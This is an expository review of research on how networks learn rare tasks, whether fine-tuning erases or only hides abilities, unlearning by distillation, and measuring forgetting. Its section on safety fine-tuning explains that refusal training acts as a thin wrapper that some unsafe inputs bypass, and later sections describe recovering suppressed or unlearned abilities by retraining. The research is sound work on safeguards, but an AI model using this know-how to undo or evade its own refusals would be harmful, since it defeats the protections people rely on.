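A network of width 4 keeps nothing about the rare task, although it could easily learn the task's main features if trained on that task alone. The network needs width 5 to keep the rare task's first feature and width 10 to keep the second. Changing the data can have the same effect as adding width. If the rare task made up 6 percent of the mixture instead of 5, a network of width 4 would keep its first feature.

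Whether the network keeps a task's features depends on the task's complexity as well as its frequency. Huang and colleagues call a task more complex if it needs more features to account for most of its output. If the rare task had the same total strength spread evenly over ten features, each would have a utility of about 0.008, and a network narrower than 11 would keep none of them. When Huang and colleagues varied complexity across the 32 tasks, some features of rare tasks entered the network before the weaker features of more common tasks, as their utilities predicted.

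The trained networks closely matched the theory. In the simplest version, each task had a single feature, so the *k*-th most common task should need a width of *k*. The measured widths matched this prediction almost perfectly, apart from small gaps where Huang and colleagues had not tried every width. In the main version, they also extended training from 100,000 steps to a million at six widths, but the tasks that had not fitted by 100,000 steps did not improve.

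### The update-and-forget loop

The ranking by utility describes the network at the end of training. During training, even a narrow network learns something whenever it receives examples of a rare task, but then loses it. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a single neuron and two tasks with one feature each. An angle describes what the neuron represents, from only the common task's feature at 0° to only the rare task's at 90°. When the angle is small, an update on the rare task multiplies it by about 1 + 2*η*, where *η* is the learning rate, and an update on the common task multiplies it by about 1 − 2*η*.

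With a learning rate of 0.01, one update on the rare task increases the angle by 2 percent. If 100 updates on the common task follow, only about 13 percent of the angle is left. When the next rare example arrives, the neuron is even closer to the common task than before. Huang and colleagues call this an update-and-forget loop. When they gave a similar model two neurons and a mixture of 90 percent common and 10 percent rare examples, each neuron specialised in one task, and the network learned both.

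Extra width helps because it leaves less of the common tasks to learn. Huang and colleagues prove that the size of the gradient from the common tasks is at most proportional to the square root of the part of their output that the network cannot yet produce, so reducing that part to a quarter halves the limit. In the two-task example with four units, an update that turned one unit towards the rare task would replace a common-task feature of utility 0.059 with a rare-task feature of utility 0.050, and later updates would reverse it. With a fifth unit, the competing common-task feature has a utility of only 0.038, so the rare-task feature can stay.

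To test whether forgetting between exposures matters, Huang and colleagues changed the timing of the rare examples but kept their total number fixed. They withheld the rarest task for a set number of steps, from 64 to 1,280, then put all the missed examples into one batch. The rarest task made up about 0.06 percent of the data, so a gap of 1,280 steps produced a batch with nearly 400 rare examples out of 512. At every width, networks trained with longer gaps had learned less of the rare task by the end of training, but narrow networks lost much more. Their representation of the task improved after each of these batches and faded almost completely before the next, while wide networks kept enough of each improvement to build on it.

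The experiment equalises the number of examples but not the size of the updates. The optimiser limits how far one batch can move the weights, so 400 examples in a single batch may teach the network less than 400 spread over many batches, even if it forgets nothing. This could explain some of the harm from long gaps, but not the forgetting between batches that Huang and colleagues measured directly in the narrow networks.

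### Rare tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo language models of 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, to which they added one of two procedural tasks that the text was unlikely to contain. They chose 100 tokens at random from the vocabulary and gave each a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by a label that shows whether the first has the lower value. In the addition task, two tokens are followed by a third whose value is the sum of their values modulo 100. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, half for training and half for testing.

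The frequency of each task ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Training lasted about 50,000 batches, so at the lowest frequency the model saw each training pair only about once. Larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones, and answered both training and held-out pairs correctly. On modular addition, only the larger models showed grokking, and only when the task was frequent enough.

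The effect of model size depended on how often the task appeared. Huang and colleagues compared models at points in training where they predicted ordinary text equally well. When the comparison task appeared roughly 10 to 100 times per batch, models of all sizes had about the same loss on it at these points, so larger models were only learning faster. When it appeared once per batch, the smaller models fell behind one by one, and their losses on the task levelled off at different values.

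They also repeated the timing experiment by adding 1 comparison example every batch, 10 every 10 batches, and so on up to 100 every 100. Short gaps made almost no difference, but longer ones left the model with a higher loss on the task. In these language models, too, how well the model learned depended on more than the number of examples.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the models had learned the rule by looking inside them for the hidden order of the 100 tokens. In a model that had clearly learned the comparison task, they found a single direction in the first layer that encoded a token's place in the order. When they replaced the value along this direction with the value from another example, the answer changed accordingly in 96 percent of cases, which shows that the model used the order to answer. Networks trained only on modular addition are known to use a few strong Fourier frequencies,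 so for that task they counted the frequencies that were at least twice as strong as expected by chance. Features were clearer in both tasks when the model was larger or the task appeared more often in training, and models with clearer features also did better on held-out pairs.

The evidence for interference comes from gradients. Huang and colleagues added 100 comparison examples every 100 batches and examined the neurons in the first MLP that mattered most for the task. They measured the cosine between each batch's gradient and the gradient that would best improve the task, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In batches that contained the task, the cosine averaged 0.08 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 for the 300-million-parameter model. A cosine of 0.08 is a weak but fairly consistent push (the standard deviation was 0.02), although The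 Decoder's news report on the study, *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills*, describes the larger model as being pushed clearly towards the right answer.

Huang and colleagues then measured the gradient from the ordinary text alone. Its cosine similarity with the task gradient averaged almost exactly zero in the 1-billion-parameter model, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with a standard deviation of 0.09. They interpret this as random interference that drowns out the task.

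The positive average fits this interpretation poorly, because a positive cosine means that the ordinary text was pushing the model *towards* the task. The variation in the cosine between batches is better evidence. Some of that variation would depend on width alone, since random directions are closer to perpendicular in higher dimensions. The 1-billion-parameter model is about 11 times as wide as the 20-million one, which would shrink a typical random cosine by a factor of about 3 if the number of neurons is the same. This effect of width fits the idea that wider models have less interference, but unlike the theory, it does not require them to have finished learning the common tasks. The timing experiment provides stronger evidence, because Huang and colleagues changed the gaps directly and measured the effect on learning.

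### Capacity, speed or interference?

Larger models may also learn more for simpler reasons. A small model may be unable to represent the task (a limit of expressivity), or it may need more examples to learn it (lower sample efficiency). Huang and colleagues regard these explanations as complementary to theirs. They also note that they did not test larger language models, models trained for much longer, or a wider range of tasks and frequencies.

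Expressivity cannot be the whole explanation for the comparison task, because the smaller models progressed about as much as the larger ones when the task was more frequent. However, a model may have room for a task but not for that task and everything else in the data. The artificial mixture has this limit, since a network of width 4 in the two-task example cannot keep five features, whatever the order or timing of the examples. Interference explains how training removes the rare feature, but limited capacity is the reason the network cannot keep every feature.

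Sample efficiency seems to explain the results at higher frequencies, where the larger models' only advantage was speed. At lower frequencies, a model that learns extremely slowly is hard to distinguish from one that will never learn. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) trained Pythia models for much longer on rare material. It mixed web text with short biographies of 320,000 invented people and tested whether the models could recall details such as a person's birth city. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25 percent of the data or less, and improved steadily only above 30 percent. At 20 percent, it still recalled almost nothing after about 3,000 exposures to each biography.

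Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack of limited size. It reduces its average loss most by using its capacity where each unit gives the largest improvement, and at first that is on web text. The biographies made up a large share of the data, but there were so many that each fact appeared rarely. When Gu and colleagues randomly discarded some biographies and repeated the rest more often, models memorised more biographies in total. This would be expected if the frequency of each fact matters more than the biographies' share of the dataset.

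The 70-million-parameter model also took longer to reach a given accuracy as the share of biographies in the data fell. Above 40 percent, halving the share roughly doubled the time. At lower shares, the time grew exponentially or even faster. A model capable of learning the biographies could therefore fail to do so in any practical amount of training time.

Storing 320,000 biographies takes far more capacity than learning one rule, so the knapsack explanation is more convincing for the biographies than for Huang and colleagues' comparison task. But Gu and colleagues found a similar threshold for a procedural task, calculating the slope of a line through two points. Increasing a task's frequency may therefore be a more efficient way to teach it to a small model than making the model larger, as Huang and colleagues suggest. The increase also leaves fewer training examples for other tasks.

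### When tasks help each other

In Huang and colleagues' artificial mixture, no two tasks share a feature, so tasks can only compete. Real tasks often share parts. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether learning one operation can make another easier. The study used ListOps, a collection of nested expressions such as MAX(3, ADD(9, 8)), which equals 7 modulo 10. The operations included maximum, minimum, median, modular addition and modular multiplication. The networks wrote out intermediate steps, and every test expression contained a combination of numbers absent from training.

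Both and colleagues measured the smallest network that could learn each operation, defined as the size at which accuracy reached 80 percent of its eventual maximum. The maximum and minimum operations needed the smallest networks, while addition needed one roughly ten times as large. Training on addition and multiplication together, modulo 20, reduced the size needed for addition by a factor of 2.5. Across a range of non-prime moduli, the average reduction was a factor of 3.6. With prime moduli, training on multiplication as well did not help.

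They attribute the difference to divisibility. Modulo 20, a product is even whenever either number is even, so a network that learns to separate odd from even numbers can predict part of the answer. The same distinction helps with addition, where two odd or two even numbers give an even sum. Both and colleagues examined the vectors for the numbers and found that networks trained on addition and multiplication had grouped them by their remainders after division by factors of the modulus. Networks trained only on addition had done so weakly or not at all. A prime modulus has no such factors, so multiplication is about as hard as addition and gives the network no easier pattern to start from.

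Training on addition together with alternating addition and subtraction did not reduce the network size needed for either task, even though the procedures seem closely related. Both and colleagues also shuffled the answers in the addition table while keeping *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*. Training with maximum and median helped networks learn ordinary addition but made the shuffled table harder to learn. The easier tasks evidently helped by encouraging the network to represent numerical order, which is useless for a random table.

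The benefit also remained after the easier task was removed. In one experiment, a network started with both addition and multiplication and gradually switched to addition alone. It exceeded 95 percent accuracy, while a network trained only on addition stayed near 15 percent. In another, networks first trained on maximum and median could later learn addition at about a seventh of the usual size. Networks this small could therefore represent addition, so those trained only on addition must have failed because training did not find the solution.

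Some of the advantage of mixed training could come from having more data or from stopping training too early. In a simpler version with expressions of three numbers, networks trained on 900 addition examples reached about 50 percent accuracy, while those that also received 900 examples each of maximum and median reached 100 percent. Both and colleagues stopped these runs when the loss stopped improving, which can end training too early on a task with long plateaus. With much longer training, networks did learn addition alone, but they still needed to be considerably larger than those trained on the mixture. Mixed training also helped when the total was fixed at 900 examples, with only 300 of them for addition. The size of the benefit is less certain for permutations. Both and colleagues report that practising on parts of a permutation reduced the required size by a factor of five to six,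 but an appendix lists 1,100 parameters with this practice and 1,900 without it for 90 percent accuracy, a factor of less than two.

A network may need easier tasks to learn a harder one. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, extended the sparse parity mixture so that some problems combined others. Four simple problems each required the parity of four bits, and a combined problem required the parity of all 16. Of 40 networks trained on all five problems, 27 learned the combined one, but none of 40 trained on the combined problem alone did, even after 2 billion examples. A network that already computes the four smaller parities only has to combine four results, while one that starts from the 16 bits has almost no signal to learn from.

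This contradicts the quantization model's assumption that skills are independent and that frequency alone determines the order of learning. A network may learn a rare skill early if common tasks teach its parts, or may never learn it if they don't. However, the parity of several parities is itself one larger parity, so a network can ignore the hierarchy. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) avoids this by combining the smaller parities with NAND, an operation that outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1, so the order of combination generally affects the answer. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark call their task fairly contrived and do not know how often real tasks depend on each other so strongly. They note that a self-driving car, for example, can learn to drive without first learning from a large body of text.

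## Testing whether fine-tuning has erased an algorithm or only hidden it

Narrow networks can lose a rare task when updates for common tasks overwrite what they have learned. Fine-tuning can also make a network stop performing a task, but the old algorithm may still be in the network. Researchers cannot tell from wrong answers alone whether the algorithm remains, so they have to look inside the network, alter it or train it again.

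### The counting experiments

Jain and colleagues studied this with a transformer of about 3 million parameters and strings of 250 letters drawn from a grammar. In the counting task, the network has to count how often a named letter appears in the last 40 positions. They pretrained the network on five kinds of counting and indexing problems, fine-tuned it only on counting "b", and checked whether it could still count "a".

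In pretraining, "b" was the letter to count in 0.1, 10 or 30 percent of the counting problems, and "a" was the letter in most of the others. In fine-tuning, the share of strings with a planted correlation, in which "b" appeared exactly once more than "a", varied between experiments. The experiments also compared a medium learning rate of 10⁻⁵ with a small one of 10⁻⁶, reportedly 10 and 100 times lower than the average rate in pretraining. Some used a larger rate of 10⁻⁴.

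In the paper's terms, an old ability is "strongly relevant" if it helps with the new task in general, and "weakly relevant" if it helps only on data with the planted correlation. Counting "a" is weakly relevant, because adding 1 to that count gives the right answer only on correlated strings. A network with enough practice counting "b" already has a strongly relevant ability.

The table shows accuracy on test strings without the correlation, after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning at the medium rate. Before fine-tuning, all these networks counted "a" almost perfectly. Those that had often been trained to count "b" did so almost perfectly too, while the others counted it correctly 27 percent of the time.

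| Share of "b" problems in pretraining | Fine-tuning strings with the correlation | Accuracy on "a" | Accuracy on "b" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | 10.2% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | All | 17.5% | 0% |
| 30% | None | 97.5% | 100% |
| 30% | All | 41.2% | 19.6% |

The network that had rarely counted "b" and was fine-tuned only on correlated strings could no longer count either letter reliably, but it still got every "b" problem right when the correlation was present. A network that counted "a" and added 1, whichever letter the problem named, would behave similarly. Jain and colleagues call this kind of added step a wrapper, meaning a small change that alters the output of an otherwise intact ability. They often found wrappers in the later layers.

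### Removing the wrapper

If a wrapper is hiding the old ability, removing the wrapper should restore the ability. To find which weights to remove, Jain and colleagues calculated the gradient for each weight, which measures how the loss on counting "a" responds to a small change in that weight. Setting a weight *w* to zero changes the loss by roughly −*w* times its gradient. For example, removing a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 should lower the loss by about 0.1.

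In networks rarely trained on "b", they removed the neurons for which this product was largest. After fine-tuning at the small learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored performance on the old task, while accuracy on "b" fell. In a network compiled with Tracr and fine-tuned on correlated strings, removing a single weight raised accuracy at counting "a" by more than 60 percent. The network still gave a range of answers afterwards, so the gain did not come from giving one common count every time.

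Deleting a few neurons is unlikely to build a counting algorithm, so most of the algorithm must have been there already. However, pruning uses the old task's gradient to choose which neurons to delete, so it is itself a slight form of training. Applying the same pruning to a network that had never counted "a" would show how much this matters. The result also depended on the learning rate. At 10⁻⁴, among networks that had rarely practised "b", pruning restored the old task only in those fine-tuned on correlated strings.

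### Reading the old count from inside

Jain and colleagues also trained linear probes, the kind of simple readout their definition of a capability uses, on the output of each of the six transformer blocks. In most of the fine-tuned networks, the probes could read the count of "a" about as well as in the pretrained network. They did worse when the network had rarely been trained to count "b" and the learning rate was medium. The count of "a" usually remained readable even after the network was fine-tuned to give the count of "b" when asked for "a".

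The pretrained network provides a useful upper limit on probe accuracy, but the experiment also needs an untrained network for comparison, because the probe might have learned to count roughly on its own. Even if a probe succeeds, the network may not use the information.

Another experiment avoids both problems because it neither uses a probe nor changes the fine-tuned network. Jain and colleagues gave the counting task three names. In pretraining, they used the first name for counting "a", "b" and "c", and the other two only for counting "a". They then fine-tuned the network to count "b" under the first name. Afterwards, the network failed to count "a" under that name but still counted it perfectly under the other two, provided it had often practised counting "b" in pretraining. Fine-tuning had changed which instructions triggered the ability without removing it.

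### Reverse fine-tuning

In reverse fine-tuning, researchers retrain the fine-tuned network on its original task. If the old ability returns after a few steps, fine-tuning probably did not change it much. Jain and colleagues compared the retrained network with a control that they had pretrained to count "b" and then trained to count "a" for the first time. The control could already process the strings and count a letter, so any advantage the retrained network had should come from earlier experience with "a" or from broader pretraining.

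Networks that had often been trained on "b" took 100 to 1,000 steps to count "a" well again, while those that had rarely been trained on it took about 3,000. The control took 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the medium learning rate, whereas the fine-tuned networks also recovered at the small one.

The recovery in 100 to 1,000 steps is good evidence that much of the algorithm survived, but the recovery in 3,000 steps is weaker evidence because it took only a third less training time than the control. In the networks that needed 3,000 steps, fine-tuning may have damaged part of the algorithm, or gradient descent may be slow to undo the wrapper.

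Fine-tuning can also damage old abilities. The compiled networks, which Jain and colleagues trained with a different optimiser, recovered the old count after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01, even when the reverse fine-tuning used a rate of 0.0001, but did not recover it after fine-tuning at 0.1. The claim that fine-tuning leaves old abilities intact therefore holds only when the learning rate is low enough.

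### Stories with a twist

Jain and colleagues repeated the test on language models with 91 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a dataset of children's stories written by language models. Labels indicate whether a story has features such as a twist. The researchers fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists, then trained them on stories with twists again. One fine-tuning method left out all stories with twists. Another also put the "twist" label on stories without one, so that the models learned to ignore the label. The control was a model that had never trained on stories with twists.

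The table shows the share of generated stories that a classifier judged to have a twist. The classifier, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5, was 92 percent accurate on test stories. Both fine-tuned models in the table used the medium learning rate.

| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without twists | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Fine-tuned without twists, with false labels | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
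| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The model fine-tuned with false labels and the control both started out writing stories with twists 12 percent of the time. After 30 steps the false-label model was well ahead, but by 3,000 steps its advantage had gone, so a test that checked only at the end would have missed it. Fine-tuning on data that left out stories with twists hardly hid the ability, since that model still wrote them 44 percent of the time. The percentages are also noisy. With a third method of fine-tuning, the share fell from 88 to 50 percent between steps 30 and 300.

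### What fast relearning can establish

A network that relearns a task faster than a suitable control must have kept something useful, but not necessarily the whole algorithm. If fine-tuning destroyed a network's rule for carrying but left its rule for adding single digits, the network would probably relearn addition faster than an untrained network would learn it. Jain and colleagues' conclusion is convincing mainly because the results from pruning, probing and the alternative names all support it.

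Retraining also teaches the network the task, which makes it hard to separate recovery from new learning. Researchers can reduce this problem by leaving the answers out of the retraining data. Following earlier work by Deeb and Roger, *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) applies this kind of test to language models from which researchers had tried to erase 18 concepts. The retraining paragraphs discuss each concept but do not directly answer the test questions, so a model that can answer them afterwards probably still had the information. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which language models recovered lost mathematical ability after brief training on chat responses from non-mathematical sources, which could hardly have taught them the mathematics again.

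The choice of control can even reverse the conclusion. *UNO* (2025) tested image generators that had been trained to stop producing a particular kind of image. It retrained them briefly on 20 examples and compared them with networks trained from the start without such images. On handwritten digits, the altered networks produced fewer of the forbidden images than the controls did. On faces, one type of network recovered the forbidden feature more readily than its control. These were single runs, but without the controls, any recovery might have looked like evidence of a hidden ability.

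### Why the output changes before the representation

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long a hidden ability lasts. They pretrained transformers on 16-token strings from a grammar with four levels of rules and six possible expansions for every symbol, then fine-tuned them on strings that used only three of the six. Before fine-tuning, about half of the rules used in the strings the networks generated were among those later excluded, but that share soon fell almost to zero during fine-tuning.

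Yet when these unused rules appeared earlier in a string, the networks could still interpret them and predict what came next. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues confirmed the result with a linear probe trained only on strings without the unused rules and tested on strings with them. The probe could not have learned the unused rules itself, so this design avoids much of the uncertainty in the counting experiments.

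When Luo and colleagues tripled the learning rate, the output changed about three times as fast and the representations deteriorated about nine times as fast. This matches a steady push on the output and a random drift in the representations. Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, makes steps of about the same size *η*, the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. If the steps all point the same way, *t* of them move a weight about *ηt*, so moving it a distance *d* takes about *d*/*η* steps. If they point in random directions, they mostly cancel and move it only about *η*√*t*, so the same distance takes about (*d*/*η*)² steps.

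To test the explanation, they changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The output then stopped changing, but the representations deteriorated at the same rate as before. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values slowed the deterioration, and a strong enough pull prevented it, while the network still avoided the unused rules.

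Random drift could also explain why old abilities survived small learning rates so much better in Jain and colleagues' experiments. A rate ten times higher would cause the same drift in a hundredth of the steps. The comparison is loose, because they used a different task and changed the learning rate during training. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that larger learning rates also cause substantial losses of earlier abilities in Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. But it measured only performance, so the abilities may have been hidden rather than erased.

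Luo and colleagues also used their networks to test relearning speed as a sign of erasure. They stopped fine-tuning at different points, trained the network on the full grammar again, and recorded how long it took to resume using the missing rules. With more fine-tuning, relearning began to take longer while the probe could still read the representations almost perfectly. The further fine-tuning had made the missing rules less probable, so the network needed more steps to undo the suppression.

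For the simplest rules, which govern neighbouring tokens, a fine-tuned network always took longer to recover than a new network took to learn them. For the higher-level rules, it recovered much faster than a new network learned, until the representations deteriorated. These results come from a single seed, but they show that slow relearning does not prove that an ability is gone.

The same order of events appeared in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned only on English. It stopped writing French long before step 100, but its representations of French deteriorated only after step 100. When Luo and colleagues put French back in the training data, the model recovered it immediately if they did so by step 100, and relearned it much more slowly if they did so later.

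### Safety fine-tuning as a wrapper

Developers use fine-tuning to make language models refuse harmful requests, so it matters whether this removes an ability or only restricts its use. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied this question with a procedural task. They trained a network to apply operations to strings from a grammar. They then marked certain combinations of operation and string as unsafe and fine-tuned the network to answer those with a single refusal token and all others as before.

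Fine-tuning made small changes to the MLP weights. These strongly affected the network's internal activity on unsafe inputs but barely changed it on safe ones, so the two kinds of input formed separate clusters. Similar clusters appeared in Llama chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Enlarging the weight changes strengthened the refusals without harming performance on safe inputs. Some unsafe inputs still got past the refusals. These inputs produced internal activity similar to that of safe inputs, and the network carried out the operation, so it had kept the ability.

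A hidden ability may not always be so easy to expose. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studied a very small network trained to suppress one of its outputs. Resetting a single bias (an adjustable constant added to a unit) to its value from before the suppression partly brought the output back. The same reset did not bring it back when the network could also adapt its internal representation during suppression. Failing to recover an ability by one method is therefore weak evidence that the ability is gone.

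### Copying the outputs into a new network

Fine-tuning can leave much of an ability behind, so training the network to match the outputs of one that never had the ability might work better. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this with arithmetic in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained an original network on English text and all four arithmetic operations, and a filtered network on the same material with multiplication and division replaced by more English text.

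Lee and colleagues then used distillation, which trains one network to reproduce another's output probabilities, to make both the original network and a fresh network with random starting weights imitate the filtered one. Both learned to imitate it nearly perfectly, including on multiplication and division. The researchers then trained all three networks on multiplication and division for 500 steps at several learning rates. The original network relearned these operations quickly, while the fresh network was about as slow as the filtered one. The researchers found the same pattern when they tried to remove Korean from a model with 100 million parameters trained on English and Korean.

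The original and fresh networks had the same teacher and gave almost the same outputs, so the difference in relearning must come mainly from what remained in the original network's weights. A network may therefore still have an ability even when its behaviour nearly perfectly suggests otherwise. The fresh network avoids this problem because it never had the old weights and learns only from the teacher's outputs.

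A developer usually has no filtered network to imitate, so Lee and colleagues suppressed the unwanted ability with existing methods and distilled the resulting network (the teacher) into a fresh one. With all three methods they tried, the fresh network relearned the ability more slowly than the teacher did. In arithmetic, the benefit was smallest for a method whose teacher scored 62 percent on addition and subtraction and 6.8 percent on multiplication and division. The best teacher scored 80 percent and 1.3 percent on the same tasks. Distillation copies the teacher's outputs, so it cannot restore useful abilities the teacher has lost or remove unwanted ones it still shows.

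Distilling into a fresh network takes about as much computing as training a new model. To use less, Lee and colleagues damaged the suppressed network by shrinking all its weights and adding random noise, then repaired it by distillation. More damage made the unwanted ability harder to relearn but required more computing to repair. At the strongest setting, the repaired network resisted relearning as well as a network trained from scratch on filtered data, with 60 to 80 percent of the computing. The method also required labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

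The method worked less well when Lee and colleagues tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks from Gemma-2-2B, an existing language model with 2 billion parameters. The model became harder to retrain, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by an average of 4.88 percent, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015 percent as much data as its original pretraining. Any large enough network can eventually learn multiplication from enough examples, so distillation can at best produce a network that is no easier to retrain than one that never had the ability.

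## Measuring what is forgotten when a trained network learns something new

To measure forgetting, researchers first train a network until it has the abilities they want to track, and record its scores. They then train it on something new and measure separately how well it learned the new material (plasticity) and how much of the old it kept (stability, or retention). They need both measurements because a network can retain everything simply by failing to learn the new material.

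Peng and colleagues used this two-stage protocol to find out which parts of a transformer can change without destroying what it has already learned. Their network has eight layers, a width of 512 and 25 million parameters. They first trained the whole network on 196,000 random sequences and on breadth-first search, where it reached 93 percent accuracy. They then trained copies of it on either depth-first search or a new set of random sequences.

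In each second-stage run, they updated one type of module in every layer and froze the rest. The modules were the query-key weights (QK), which determine how much each token attends to the others; the value-output weights (VO), which determine what information attention passes between tokens; and the MLPs. QK and VO have 4.2 million parameters each, and the MLPs have 15.7 million. For a fairer comparison, they also trained the MLPs with only about 4.2 million trainable parameters, either by updating a random subset of the MLP units or by using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

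### Memory in bits per parameter

The number of bits the network has stored about one of the 64-token random sequences is

max(0, 63 × 11 + Σ log₂ *p*ₜ),

where *p*ₜ is the probability the network gives to the correct token at position *t*, given the correct earlier tokens, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. A network that guesses uniformly gives every token a probability of 1/2,048. The logarithm of that is −11, so the total is zero. A token with a probability of 1/2 contributes −1 instead of −11, a saving of 10 bits. If every token had that probability, the sequence would count for 630 of a possible 693 bits. If the network does worse than guessing, the sequence counts as zero. Adding up all the sequences and dividing by the number of parameters gives the memory in bits per parameter.

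Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained transformers on increasingly large sets of random sequences until the total amount memorized stopped rising. Across 16 combinations of depth and width, this limit averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so most of the extra bits were not used for memorization. These are lower bounds, because models might store more with better training.

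Peng and colleagues' collection contains about 136 million bits, roughly 1.5 times what their network could hold. The network stored about 90 million bits, or 3.60 per parameter, so it was full when the second stage began. A full network might forget only because it has no free space, so they repeated the experiment with a collection half the size of the network's estimated capacity. The differences between modules were much the same.

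### Equal learning, unequal forgetting

In the table, the two columns after the module names come from training on depth-first search, and the last two from training on new sequences.

| Part updated | Depth-first accuracy | Old memory kept | New bits per trained parameter | Breadth-first tokens still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QK | about 91.2% | 54% | 1.54 | 22.8% |
| VO | about 91.2% | 19% | 2.30 | almost 0% |
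| All MLP units | 90.5% | 28% | 2.80 | 49.0% |
| Random subset of MLP units | about 86% | 39% | 2.70 | 59.5% |

QK and VO learned depth-first search equally well, but updating VO destroyed far more of the old memory. VO stored fewer new bits per parameter than the MLPs did, so an unusual ability to store sequences doesn't explain the difference. How much a module can learn is therefore a poor predictor of how much old memory is lost when it changes.

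The number of trained parameters explains only part of the difference. Updating a subset of the MLP units preserved more memory than updating all of them, but the network learned the new search less well. LoRA, with about as many trained parameters as the subset, preserved only 26 percent. QK did better than every version of the MLPs. However, Peng and colleagues report a single default learning rate for these runs, and larger learning rates can cause more forgetting. VO might have looked less destructive if they had tuned the rate for each module.

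### Why the choice of score matters

Exact-match accuracy on breadth-first search fell to zero after the networks memorised new sequences, whichever module had changed. Differences between the modules appeared only in per-token accuracy, shown in the last column of the table.

Accuracy per token can also mislead, because every third token in a search answer is the same marker, which introduces a link. A network that had forgotten how to search but remembered the format would still get about a third of the tokens right. The networks with updated QK or VO scored below that, so they had lost at least part of the format. They may have been answering graph questions with the kind of random symbols they had just learned to produce. Scoring the node names separately from the markers would help show whether they had also lost the ability to search.

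Measuring memory in bits has a similar weakness. Suppose learning depth-first search moves 99 percent of the network's probability to symbols that are wrong for the old sequences, but leaves the relative probabilities of all other symbols unchanged. The probability of each correct token falls by a factor of 100, so encoding it takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 more bits. A token that used to save 10 bits now saves 3.4. The measure would show a loss of about two thirds, even though the network could still distinguish the correct token from those other symbols just as well.

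### Separating storage from access

To find out what each module contributes, Peng and colleagues reset one module to random weights and retrained the whole network. If the rest of the network still contains most of an ability, the ability should return quickly.

Breadth-first search eventually returned after every reset, fastest when the MLPs were reset, then VO, then QK, and slowest when all of attention was reset. The MLPs have the most parameters, so the size of the reset cannot explain this order. Breadth-first search therefore seems to depend mainly on attention.

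To test memory of random sequences, the researchers reset a module in a network trained only on such sequences, retrained the network on 10 percent of them, and tested it on the other 90 percent. A speed test would not work here, because the network could memorise the sequences again. The network could not guess the remaining sequences from the retraining data, so any memory of them that returned must have survived in the other modules. The table gives the highest share that returned.

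| Size of the memorised collection | QK reset | VO reset | MLP reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of QK's capacity | 42.45% | 35.39% | 0.00% |
| 75% of the MLPs' capacity | 2.91% | 4.89% | 0.02% |
| 1.5 times the whole network's capacity | about 1.8% | about 1.8% | 0.26% |

With the smallest collection, QK or VO alone could have stored everything, yet nothing could be recovered after resetting the MLPs, while much could be recovered after resetting QK or VO. Peng and colleagues conclude that the MLPs store most of the sequences and attention gives access to them. Retraining on a small sample can rebuild that access, but it cannot restore sequences that were stored in the reset module.

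This reasoning is better supported for the memory that returned than for the memory that did not. With the larger collections, over 95 percent of the memory failed to return after QK or VO was reset. Those modules may have stored some of it, or the sample may have been too small to rebuild access to a larger memory. The rise from 0.00 to 0.26 percent after an MLP reset also suggests that attention stores a tiny share of the sequences when the MLPs are full.

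### Replay

Replay means mixing some old data into the new training. When Peng and colleagues added 1 percent of the old sequences to the training on depth-first search, the network kept 80 percent of its old memory with QK updates, 76 percent with VO updates and 56 percent with MLP updates. Without replay, it had kept less with VO updates than with MLP updates. Accuracy on depth-first search stayed about the same.

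Even if the network memorised the replayed sequences perfectly, they could account directly for at most about 1.5 percentage points of these figures. Almost all of VO's improvement therefore came from sequences that the network did not train on again. This fits the idea that changing VO mostly disrupts access to the memory, which a few examples can protect or restore. It is less clear whether the memory was recoverable in the runs without replay, because replay changed the course of training from the start. Retraining those finished networks on 1 percent of the sequences would test this.

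Replay may not require stored data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 2 million parameters on addition, digit reversal, sorting and addition modulo 1,000, one after another. Normally, the network forgot each task when it learned the next. But when they had it generate examples of the earlier tasks before each new one and mixed these into the training data, it forgot none of them.

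However, replay cannot free up capacity. Marek and colleagues trained networks with 6 million parameters on English and then on Spanish. During the Spanish training, they penalized changes in each network's predictions on text it had generated beforehand. A network pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. One pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter had little capacity left and could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other.

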